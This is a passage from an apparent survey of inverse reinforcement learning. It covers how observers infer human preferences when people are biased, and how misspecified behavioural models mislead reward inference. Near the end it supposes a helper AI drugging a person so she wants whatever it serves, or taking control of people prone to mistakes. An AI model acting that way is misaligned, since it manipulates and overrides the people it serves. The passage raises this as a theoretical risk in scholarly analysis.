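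One walker takes the shortest route to the café but passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in there instead, even though another branch of the shop was nearer to where she began. The program infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them when she passed the shop.

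Another walker reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. She may be sophisticated. If the noodle shop is closed, she may instead have been heading there because she thought it was open. The program keeps both explanations and links each to a different set of preferences. A strong liking for noodles is probable only if she thought the noodle shop was open.

The researchers then compared the program with people. In the first experiment, 120 people rated explanations of the two walks after seeing the walker prefer the café on earlier days. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the first walk and avoiding temptation highest for the second. In the second experiment, 31 people explained one walk and 40 the other in their own words, without seeing the walker's earlier choices. The program and the participants agreed on the three most likely kinds of explanation,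 and both put false beliefs and simple preferences ahead of temptation.

In their third experiment, Evans and colleagues asked 50 people about someone who went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once, the second time by the long route. The program gave a 59 per cent probability that this person preferred the café, and 54 per cent of participants said the same. The margin of error on the participants' figure is 7 points, so they may have been evenly split. Still, if people just counted visits, most would have chosen the doughnuts, as a model that leaves out temptation does. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a better standard than human judgement, because people and a program can agree and both be wrong.

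### When irrational behaviour reveals more

It would be natural to expect that a person's biases always make her wants harder to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a bias can make them easier to infer if the observer knows what it is. They began with the Bellman update, the calculation that a rational planner repeats to find the value of each state:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

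They then changed one part at a time to create biased planners.

| Bias | Change to the calculation |
|---|---|
| Random error | Replace the maximum with the Boltzmann rule |
| Illusion of control | Make likely results seem likelier than they are, or the reverse |
| Optimism or pessimism | Raise or lower the probability of good results |
| Loss aversion | Make losses weigh more than equal gains |
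| Caring about peaks | Replace the sum of rewards with something closer to the largest one |
| Short-sightedness | Lower γ, or look only a few steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discount the near future more steeply than the far future |

The researchers used simulation so they could check each inference against the true reward, which nobody could do with real people. They generated 20 random environments with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions, and gave the observer records of 3, 15 or 30 steps. When the observer knew the planner's exact bias, every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that led to better inference than perfect rationality did, given enough data. With 30 steps, a strong optimism bias was the most informative.

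Biased planners can reveal more about their reward than rational ones, because their behaviour may depend on parts of the reward that don't affect what a rational planner does. In a driving simulation, the researchers varied how far ahead the driver planned while merging into traffic. There were four possible reward functions, so an observer who had learned nothing would give the true one a probability of 25 per cent.

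| Steps the driver plans ahead | Typical probability given to the true reward | Score of a car using a reward learned by a second method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.94 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.98 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.86 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four reward functions, so the observer learned almost nothing about which one the driver had. The more short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed and merged if they didn't.

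Chan and colleagues also prove that the difference can be as large as possible. In some problems with one state and two actions, a Boltzmann-rational person reveals her reward function completely, while a perfectly rational one reveals nothing. As in the choice between pie and cake, the Boltzmann-rational person's occasional mistakes show how strong her preference is.

All of this depends on the observer knowing the bias. When the researchers made the observer assume that every planner was Boltzmann-rational, inference became much worse, sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial probabilities. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did. For example, a short-sighted traveller on a grid goes to a small reward nearby because she cannot see the large one further off. An observer who assumes that she saw both concludes that the large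 one isn't much better.

An approximate model was often good enough to avoid this. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength, or who mistook one form of short-sightedness for another, usually did better than one who assumed Boltzmann-rationality. But learning more from a biased person than from a rational one still requires a precise model of the bias, and real people have many biases at once. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot, though they have not tested this with people.

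### Learning the bias from data

Since nobody has a complete list of human biases, Shah and colleagues asked whether a program could learn how a person plans from examples. Examples alone are not enough, because any reward function fits any behaviour if the person could be planning in any way. They therefore assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This is a strong assumption, since people use different rules of thumb for different tasks. Even so, it is too weak to show what a person wants, because someone who succeeds at getting what she wants behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and always fails.

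To exclude the second explanation, the researchers tried two further assumptions. The first is that the observer knows the reward function in some tasks. The program trains a neural network to predict behaviour in those tasks, then holds the network fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain behaviour in the other tasks. The second is only that the person is close to optimal. The program first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

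They tested both on 8,000 demonstrations in random 14-by-14 mazes. The 12 simulated demonstrators were an optimal one, two hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one and an underconfident one, each with and without Boltzmann noise. The table shows how much of the highest possible reward an optimal planner would collect using the inferred rewards.

| What the observer did | Average of all 12 | Optimal demonstrator | Optimal apart from Boltzmann noise |
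|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal planning | 67% | 87% | 9% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational planning | 80% | 74% | 91% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| Learned, starting from optimal planning | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| Learned, with no starting point | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Assumed optimal planning, with exact calculation | 72% | 98% | 9% |

Learning the demonstrators' way of planning worked better on average than either fixed assumption, but Shah and colleagues judged that gain small beside the loss from using a neural network, which plans only approximately. The last row shows why, since an exact planner scored 98 per cent with the optimal demonstrator and at least 96 per cent with every noiseless biased demonstrator except the short-sighted one. However, it failed badly with some noisy demonstrators and did worse on average than learning. The high scores may also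 reflect how forgiving the task was, because a biased demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square shows the observer where it is, which is enough to score well.

The program that learned with no starting point is the most worrying case for value learning. When the researchers moved the walls, it correctly predicted 72 per cent of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64 per cent for the same program with a starting point. Yet the rewards it inferred were nearly worthless, so anyone who judged the programs by their predictions would have picked the wrong one.

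Shah and colleagues concluded that AI systems would need a middle ground between learning everything about how people plan and assuming it. One possibility is to fix the general form of a bias and learn its strength. Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, treat people as planners with limited time to think, and infer that limit along with their goals. Their models matched or outperformed Boltzmann models at inferring destinations from routes, working out what speakers meant and predicting moves in human chess games. The inferred limits also tracked the chess players' skill.

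The strength of a bias can also vary from one answer to the next. For language models trained on people's ratings, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts the assumed β for each answer, because giving every answer to a misleading question less weight would also discount the people who were not misled.

### People who are still finding out what they like

Most of these models assume that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. But someone new to a film service may try several genres before discovering that she likes thrillers best, so her early choices are partly experiments. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about such a person's preferences. She finds out how much she enjoys each film, but the observer sees only what she picks.

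They first assume that she has no regret in the long run, meaning that the average reward she loses by not always choosing the best option shrinks to zero. The observer can then track her favourite by guessing that it is whatever she chose last. The total loss from these guesses is at most slightly more than her own. But the observer cannot learn how much she likes anything else. If she picks thrillers every night from the start, she may love them and hate comedies, or she may like both equally. She has no regret either way, so the observer has no way to tell which is true.

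Their second assumption is that she follows the Boltzmann rule, using estimates of her own enjoyment that become accurate over time. The observer can then recover the whole reward function, up to a constant, from how often she has chosen each option. Her early experiments distort these frequencies less as she makes more choices. Suppose she picks between thrillers and comedies at random for 20 evenings, then picks thrillers 73 per cent of the time. If β = 1, the true reward for thrillers is about 1 higher than for comedies. The observer would estimate this difference at about 0.77 after 100 evenings and 0.97 after 1,000.

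Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the total error grows more slowly than the number of choices, as long as no option becomes too rare. The proof also assumes that the observer knows β and that the person tries every option at least once. The researchers conjecture, but have not proved, a similar result for predicting her long-run choice probabilities. The guarantee doesn't cover a person who stops experimenting too early and never finds out what she likes best, because the two assumptions about the options rule that out.

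### Several people, none of them expert

Another way to deal with mistakes is to limit the total reward a person can lose through them, without modelling their cause. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that several people share one reward function and that the observer knows an upper limit on how much reward each person loses by acting imperfectly. The observer keeps every reward function under which nobody loses more than their limit.

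Suppose two commuters use the stop under the old timetable. One always waits and the other always walks, and the observer assumes that neither loses more than 0.5 by doing so. The penalty for waiting is 1.82, so the first commuter's behaviour implies that the penalty for walking is at least 1.32, and the second's implies that it is at most 2.32. The observer gets this range without knowing which commuter is choosing well. But if the 0.5 limit is wrong, the range can exclude the true penalty. For example, if the true penalty for walking is 3, the walker is losing 1.18.

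Kim and colleagues prove that adding a person never enlarges the set of candidates, and they give an exact condition for when it shrinks. They also prove that the best policy could lose only a little under any remaining candidate if some mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour is close to optimal and their limits are small. The loss can also be small when nobody is close to optimal, provided the demonstrators cover enough different situations and their limits are nearly exact.

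They tested the second case on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the loss under the learned reward fell from 0.39 to 0.04. With maximum entropy IRL, the loss fell only from 0.56 to 0.55, because that method gives high rewards to whatever people do most often, and most of what these demonstrators did was poor.

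In a test with a small language model, five demonstrators each knew one arithmetic tool and misused the other four. The learned reward ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent for maximum entropy IRL. A reward that treated all answers alike would have scored 50 per cent.

The candidates still include a reward that is the same everywhere, so the program also needs a rule for choosing among them. Kim and colleagues choose the reward that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a policy known to be bad. When the limits are unknown, they suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking how well the resulting policy performs. An engineer can do this with arithmetic, where the right answers are available, but an observer trying to infer a person's wants would need to know what counts as performing well before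 setting the limits.

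## How far a slightly wrong model of the person misleads

Skalse and Abate point out that people's behaviour differs detectably from what the standard behavioural models generate, and they doubt that anyone will ever have an exact model outside very narrow tasks. An observer therefore needs to know how accurate a model has to be. If a nearly correct model always gave a nearly correct reward function, every advance in psychology would make value learning safer. If not, an observer with an excellent model could still be badly wrong about what the person wants. Chan and colleagues' simulations showed that a wrong model can badly mislead an observer, but not how wrong the model has to be.

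### What it means for a model to be robust

A behavioural model is robust to an error if an observer who makes that error still infers a reward function close enough to the person's true one. The observer assumes the person follows a rule f, while the person really follows a rule g. Each rule turns a reward function into a policy. Given unlimited data, the observer sees the policy g(R*), where R* is the true reward function, and settles on a reward function R_H that explains it, so f(R_H) = g(R*). Under the formal definition in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), f is robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold.

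1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), R₁ and R₂ are close enough.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), R₁ and R₂ are close enough, so the observer would also succeed if the model were right.
3. f can produce every policy that g can, so the observer never sees behaviour that the model rules out.
4. f and g are different.

R_H can count as close enough to R* by a strict standard, which requires the two to rank all policies in the same order, or by a lenient one, which requires only that they have the same best policies.

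If f meets the second condition, it is robust to g exactly when the person behaves as f predicts for someone with a different but close enough reward function. For example, if the guest choosing between pie and cake has a β of 2 and the observer assumes 1, he infers a gap of 1 between her rewards instead of 0.5. The error doubles every gap between her rewards but doesn't change their order, so it is harmless on either standard.

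### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate worked out the full list of tolerable errors for the three models that most IRL algorithms use.

| Assumed model | If the whole ranking must be right | If only the best policies must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | A wrong β, and nothing else | Any rule that gives every action some chance and makes the best actions the likeliest |
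| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on randomness, and nothing else | Some further errors, with no simple description |
| Always optimal | None | None |

The entry for the Boltzmann-rational model and best policies allows for many kinds of mistakes. The person may be careful in the morning and careless at night, and her mistakes may follow no formula, as long as the action she takes most often in each situation is the best one. Alice, who put off her paper for eight days, would not meet this condition if starting early was best for her.

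An observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule can get a person's preferences backwards if the person follows the maximum entropy model. Suppose a driver chooses between a direct road and one that later splits in two, and the direct road is better than either route along the other by 0.5. The maximum entropy model gives the direct road a weight of 1.65 and each of the other routes a weight of 1, so the driver takes the direct road 45 per cent of the time. An observer who applies the Boltzmann rule at the first junction sees the driver choose the other road more often and wrongly concludes that it is better.

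The optimality model fails because it treats every action the person ever takes as one of the best, and every action she never takes as worse. The conclusion about what she wants therefore changes whenever the set of actions she takes changes.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises these theorems as showing that a wrong behavioural model almost always produces an incorrect reward function. This is fair by the strict standard, but a helper that only needs to find the best policy can tolerate more error.

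### A slightly wrong discount factor

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even on the lenient standard. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even when such an error is small, the answer is not guaranteed to be roughly right. In 2023, Skalse and Abate had expected that it would be.

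To do so, they replaced "close enough" with the distance from 0 to 1 that they also use to study ambiguity. For each reward function, they take all the versions that differ from it only by shaping and redistribution, pick the smallest, and scale it to a length of 1. The distance, d, is half the gap between the two results. A model is then ε-robust if the first two conditions hold with d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε. This distance is useful because it limits regret, the reward lost by following the wrong policy. If R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

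J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂),

where J₁ is the value of a policy under R₁ and U is a constant. Two unrelated reward functions are typically about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate proved that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, however small, the standard models are not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. The same is true of the transition probabilities.

Suppose the woman in the game reserve has reward A, so she wants to be far from the lion. Her discount factor is 0.89, but the observer assumes it is 0.9. Under that assumption, the extreme rewards of −179 for escaping, 21 for each step spent far away and 200 for going back fit her behaviour perfectly. With the correct discount factor, the same rewards imply that she should stay beside the lion.

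Observers will often make errors of this size, since published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely. But a helper that also planned with a discount factor of 0.9 would still get her away from the lion, because the errors in its discount factor and reward function would cancel out. The harm comes when someone corrects the discount factor, or when the helper uses the reward function in a new environment, where it may be unreliable even without this error.

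The example also depends on enormous rewards that nearly cancel. At the bus stop, where the only unknown is the penalty for walking, a similar error misleads the observer much less. If the bus comes with probability 0.4 and he assumes 0.5, he concludes that the penalty is at least 1.82, when the correct bound is 2.17. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions can restore the guarantee. For instance, a wrong discount factor does no harm if only one transition carries any reward. But it is hard to choose a restriction that doesn't exclude what the person wants.

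### Slightly wrong behaviour

An observer can also be slightly wrong about the person's policy, either because he has too few observations or because she departs a little from the assumed rule in a way nobody has described. Skalse and Abate proved that a model is robust to all such small errors only if reward functions that are far apart always lead to policies that are far apart. A model is continuous if a small enough change in the rewards makes only a small change in behaviour. No continuous model meets Skalse and Abate's condition, and the Boltzmann-rational and maximum entropy models are both continuous.

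If β is 1, someone who values pie 0.01 more than cake picks it 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone who values it 0.01 less picks it 49.75 per cent. The two people behave almost identically, but their preferences are opposite, so the distance between their reward functions is 1, the largest possible.

As Skalse and Abate say, this case is not very worrying, because few people have rewards so close to zero. Serving the wrong dessert would also reduce the guest's reward by only 0.01. But requiring rewards to have a certain size does not solve the problem. A reward function can consist almost entirely of large amounts that cancel through shaping, and the small remainder that affects her choices can then favour either option.

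### When a better model does give a better answer

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They describe the reward function by a list of numbers, θ, and assume that the observer picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the assumed probabilities match the person's real ones and grows as they differ:

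KL = Σₐ P_real(a) log(P_real(a) / P_assumed(a)).

Their first theorem shows that a slightly wrong model can badly mislead the observer in tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as turning a dial. For any assumed model, any record and any positive limit on the model's error, however small, some possible person stays within that limit but leads the observer to an estimate of what she wants whose squared error is more than half the largest possible. The recorded actions are also the ones she was most likely to take.

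The proof constructs a person with a very strange bias. Suppose the observer sees someone turn a volume dial to its maximum and concludes that she likes loud music. In fact she likes quiet, but she greatly overvalues a tiny range of settings around the one she chose. The range is so narrow that it barely affects the KL divergence. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly on the recorded actions.

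They then make two assumptions that rule such people out. One is that a single θ fits the data best. The other is strong log-concavity: as θ changes, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. Roughly, once a rising reward has begun to make an action less likely, a further rise cannot make it more likely again. Under these assumptions,

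average of ‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where the average on the right is over the situations the person actually meets.

In the dessert example, the guest's real β is 2 but the observer assumes 1, so he infers a gap of 1 when the true gap is 0.5, a squared error of 0.25. At the true gap, his model predicts that she will pick pie 62 per cent of the time, but she picks it 73 per cent of the time, which gives a KL divergence of 0.026. If the gap must lie between 0 and 1, c is about 0.197 and the bound is 0.27, just above the actual squared error.

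The bound on the squared distance grows in proportion to the model's error, measured by KL divergence. Halving the KL divergence therefore lowers the bound on the distance itself by only about 29 per cent.

Hong and colleagues also derive limits on the KL divergence for particular biases. For a wrong discount factor, with k actions and rewards no larger than R_max, it is at most

2k × R_max × |γ_assumed − γ_real| / ((1 − γ_assumed)(1 − γ_real)).

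With two actions, rewards up to 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the limit is 3.6, well over a hundred times the divergence in the dessert example. A limit this loose gives little reassurance, although the real divergence may be far smaller.

### Tests on grids and a lunar lander

Hong and colleagues first tested this on three grids of 8 by 4 squares, where a simulated traveller could head for a distant goal worth 3 or settle for a nearer stop worth 1. Lava trapped anyone who stepped in it, and 30 per cent of moves went in the wrong direction. Some travellers underestimated this risk and others were short-sighted. The observer assumed neither bias and had to infer which of 64 possible values between 1 and 4 the goal had. The error in the inferred value rose with the KL divergence between the observer's model and the traveller's actual behaviour, but less than proportionally.

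The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a video game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown was the pad's position, which had 32 possibilities, and each test used 10,000 observations. Some simulated pilots misjudged the power of their engines, and others had not finished learning to fly.

Finally, the researchers recorded ten people playing a simplified version. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them and used it as the demonstrator. They then gave the observer a series of models, from a near-perfect pilot to an exact copy of the program, with mixtures in between. The closer the model was to the program, the smaller the error in the inferred position, and no small modelling error led to a very large error in that position.

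This is encouraging evidence that ordinary clumsy people are not like the strange person in the proof. But the researchers improved the model by mixing in the behaviour it was meant to predict, which a psychologist could not do. Each task also had only one unknown number, so large rewards could not cancel out.

### Why both sets of results can hold

The two teams disagree partly because they measure error differently. Their measures can even put the same two mistakes in opposite order.

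| Mistake about pie and cake | True gap | Inferred gap | Skalse and Abate's distance | Hong and colleagues' squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β is 2 but the observer assumes 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The guest is almost indifferent | 0.01 | −0.01 | 1 | 0.0004 |

Skalse and Abate's distance suits a helper that will pursue the inferred reward as far as it can, because the direction of the preference then matters. If the helper instead weighs one want against another, the size of each want matters, so the squared error is more suitable.

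Strong log-concavity makes the larger difference. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as the reward function changes, but the logarithm stays flat when the change leaves behaviour unchanged. The assumption therefore excludes every reward function that differs from the true one only by shaping or redistribution, and Skalse and Abate's results about discount factors and transition probabilities depend on those reward functions.

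Skalse and Abate object that in most real cases more than one reward function fits the data, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish when log-concavity should hold. Hong and colleagues give a simple grid where log-concavity fails. In that grid, going up is the best move when a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They warn that anyone who relied on their bound in such a case could make a catastrophic error without knowing it.

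Skalse and Abate's definition of robustness, however, is a worst case. A model fails it if a single pair of reward functions violates the definition, even if the observer would be nearly right about almost everyone. They suggest that a model could still be reliable with high probability if the true reward function is likely to be simple and the algorithm looks for simple ones.

An engineer who needs to estimate a few weights on known features can therefore expect better models of people to improve those estimates, but an observer who wants to learn a person's values in general can't assume that better models will help.

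### Options the person never considered

An observer can have the right rule for how a person chooses and still be wrong about which options she was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a woman buying peanuts. The shop sells a cheap pack in dull packaging and a flashy, expensive one with fewer peanuts. She notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

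The error enters through the sum in the Boltzmann rule, which runs over the choice set, the options she is choosing from. Suppose β is 1 and she values one of the two packs 1 unit more than the other, with each equally likely at the start to be the one she prefers. If the choice set contains both packs, three purchases of the flashy one make it 95 per cent likely that she prefers it. If it contains only the flashy pack, she was certain to buy it whichever she preferred, so the probability stays at 50 per cent.

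Freedman and colleagues simulated this problem on four 20-by-20 grids, where a person demonstrated a route past lava to a goal. They varied whether the best route was open to the person and how the robot's idea of her options differed from her real ones. Each row of the table averages 24 cases. Regret is how much less reward the robot earned than one that knew the person's real options, so a negative figure means the error helped.

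| Was the best route open to the person? | Options the robot assumed | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Too many | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 |

In each row the typical regret was zero, because the robot usually still chose a route as good as the best one. The average in the last row is high because of a few very bad results, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In one example, the person had only two routes, both poor, and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot's model of her options left out the other route and included several shorter, safer ones that she didn't have. Her choice was the worst of the routes in the model, so the robot concluded that she wanted a long walk through lava.

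The first two rows mirror each other because, when the person would choose the same route from either set, swapping her set with the robot's turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is therefore zero if each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped.

Real oversights are less evenly balanced. In another test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because that is what "goal" means to most people. The robot assumed that she had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava by never reaching the goal. This one mistake produced a regret of 0.67.

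Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming too many options, which makes the worst kind of error less likely. That would not help with the peanuts, where assuming too many options is the mistake. They argue that extra options cannot make the person's choice look like the worst one, but this holds only if she had at least two options to choose from, and the woman in the shop noticed only one. A robot could instead ask her whether she had seen the other pack.

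The observer may also know less about the situation than the person did. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that medical records may lack things the doctor could see. A doctor might withhold a drug because the patient looked frail, and if nobody wrote that down, the decision would look like a mistake or an odd preference. Their method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's actions look optimal. If a small change is enough, missing information is a plausible explanation for why they didn't look optimal before.

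### Ninety-nine boring days

Steinhardt and Evans explain why checking a model's predictions can fail to reveal that the model is wrong. Suppose a student spends 99 days on dull revision in order to pass an exam on day 100. A model in which she enjoys dull work predicts 99 per cent of her days correctly. A model that includes her goal but is slightly wrong about her plan might miss two days and score 98 per cent. An observer who chose between them by accuracy would pick the first and give her more dull work. The longer the plan, the smaller the share of days the second model can get wrong and still score higher than the first.

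One objection is that the details of her behaviour would show that she is studying for an exam. She would concentrate on the topics likely to come up, and a model that included the exam could predict this. Steinhardt and Evans think the objection is reasonable but not decisive, because a more accurate account of how something works does not always predict it better. For example, linguists describe sentences as trees of nested phrases, but programs that treated text as a simple sequence of words predicted the next word better than programs built around trees.

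They suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to what the person wants. If the student's college let her sit the exam on day 50, the first model would predict that she would keep revising, and the second that she would take the exam and stop. Her choice that day would reveal more about what she wants than all her earlier revision.

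## Whether watching alone can separate wants from mistakes

Every method so far has needed an assumption about the mistakes people make. Paul Christiano used a thought experiment to examine whether enough data could remove that need. An observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of experiences, and must find any reasonable account, even a rough one, of what that person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem because every real version is harder, and he thinks it is still wide open.

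### Why a complete record is not enough

A system can match an expert by following the table, but to do better than her, it has to know which of her actions not to copy. Suppose the table shows that a city planner would build a ring road and regret it ten years later. An assistant meant to improve on her work has to decide whether the mistake is building the road or regretting it. The table contains both the decision and the regret but doesn't mark either as a mistake. Identifying the mistake requires a model of her errors, which is why Christiano thinks that improving on the expert depends mainly on that model.

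Engineers can't train a model of human error by rewarding accurate predictions, because a model that counts the road as the mistake and one that counts the regret as the mistake predict exactly the same behaviour. Christiano doesn't expect such a model to be easy to write down either. Most existing models add random noise to a rational agent, whereas human decisions come from many entangled processes that evolution shaped. If someone did find a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, he thinks it would most likely be reproductive success, which is not what people mean by their values. Simple error models have been good enough for driving from one place to another, but he doubts that they would be good enough for designing a city or running a company. Cognitive science might one day solve the problem, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question was badly defined.

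One proposal is to treat people as good reasoners with limited time to think. For example, a man must say whether the billionth digit of pi is even, and someone will shoot him in the foot if he gets it wrong. If he does get it wrong, an observer who assumed perfect choices would conclude that he wanted to be shot. One who allowed for limited computation would conclude that he couldn't work out the digit, and would learn more from easy decisions, such as his refusal to shoot himself in the foot. This works well for arithmetic, but there are countless kinds of limited reasoner, and the observer still has to decide beforehand which kinds are likely, which is the original problem.

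### Any wants fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) state the difficulty mathematically in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the behavioural model a planner, p. The planner takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so it contains all of a person's rationality, biases and false beliefs. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. Like Christiano, they assume the observer knows the whole policy from the start, so further watching adds nothing.

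Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner turns R into π. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives, including R.

That planner is an absurd description of a person, but her behaviour provides no evidence against it. Suppose a guest orders pie, bites into it while it is too hot and burns her tongue. In each of the five accounts of her below, ordering nothing and waiting for the pie to cool are both worth 0.

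| Account | How she chooses | Reward for ordering pie | Reward for biting it while hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Takes the better action, except with hot food | 1 | −0.5 |
| Opposite of the sensible one | Takes the worse action, except with hot food | −1 | 0.5 |
| Rational pie-lover | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 1 |
| Anti-rational pie-hater | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | −1 |
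| Someone who wants nothing | Does the same things whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

All five accounts predict that she orders the pie and bites into it. A helper that believed she was a rational pie-lover would bring her another slice straight from the oven. If it believed she hated pie, it would keep pie away from her, and if it believed she wanted nothing, it would have no reason to do anything. It would bring the pie and let it cool only if it believed the sensible account.

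Armstrong and Mindermann build the last three accounts from the policy alone, and call them degenerate. The pie-lover's reward function gives 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and her planner is greedy, meaning it looks only at the next reward. The account of someone who wants nothing pairs zero reward with the indifferent planner from the proof. They get the pie-hater by negating both the pie-lover's planner and her reward. They define a negated planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R), so the two minus signs cancel and the policy stays the same, (−p)(−R) = p(R). The same step turns the sensible account into its opposite.

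The Boltzmann rule allows this reversal too. If someone picks pie over cake 73 times in 100, a β of 1 implies that pie is worth about 1 more to them than cake, while a β of −1 implies that it is worth about 1 less, because the choice probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the difference in value. IRL programs normally assume that β is positive, which is sensible, but no record of choices could confirm that assumption.

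Changing the environment doesn't help either. Amin and Singh's observer can choose any environment, but if he watched someone who always made the worst choice, he would infer the exact opposite of what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann regard their theorem as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. Bayes' rule shows where the assumption enters. To update on a policy, an observer needs its probability under each reward function:

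P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) × P(p).

The observer can't calculate this without P(p), the probability of each planner, and a person's behaviour does not supply it.

### How much a helper could lose

A cautious helper might look for a policy that is tolerable whatever the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 to show how little this can achieve. Let Reg(π, R) be the regret of policy π if the true reward function is R. Then, for any policy π the helper chooses,

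max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max_π′,R Reg(π′, R).

Some reward function makes the helper's policy at least half as bad as the worst mistake any policy could make. Let R be the reward function with the largest gap between its best and worst policies, and call that gap D. Behaviour cannot rule out either R or −R. If R is true, the helper's regret is how far its policy scores below the best policy under R. If −R is true, the ranking of policies reverses, so its regret is how far its policy scores above the worst policy under R. These two regrets add up to D, so at least one of them is D/2 or more.

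Suppose a slice of pie is worth either 1 or −1 to the guest. Compared with the best serving, a whole slice for a guest who hates pie loses 1, and so does no pie for a guest who loves it. Half a slice loses 0.5 in both cases, and the helper cannot guarantee a smaller loss. A helper that guessed the guest's taste correctly could avoid any loss, but it could not work out the right guess from the guest's behaviour.

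A complete policy also covers what the guest would do under the influence of others. A drug might, for example, make her eagerly eat whatever the helper serves. Her behaviour would fit the account that she is as rational as before and now wants whatever it serves, but it would also fit the account that her wants are unchanged and the drug has overridden them. A helper that accepted the first account could satisfy her perfectly by drugging her. Armstrong and Mindermann add that even a helper with the right account might gain by taking control of someone who makes mistakes, if it could make her pursue her wants more efficiently.

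### Why preferring simple explanations does not remove the problem

Many rules fit the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, including one that continues with 11, but most people expect 10 because the rule behind it is simpler. This preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor, means that it's usually harmless for many explanations to fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution was to show that the preference isn't enough to let an observer separate a person's wants from their mistakes.

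They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A million nines in a row have low complexity because one line of code can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because any program that prints them must more or less contain them. The usual prior based on this measure halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit (binary digit) of program.

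A programmer who has the code for the simplest pair (p, R) that fits the guest, whatever that pair is, can get the guest's policy by applying p to R. Adding an instruction to follow this policy whatever the reward gives the indifferent planner, and zero reward takes almost no code. For the pie-lover, the programmer instead adds a reward of 1 for the action this policy takes and 0 for any other, along with a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. For the pie-hater, the programmer adds a minus sign to both the reward and the planner.

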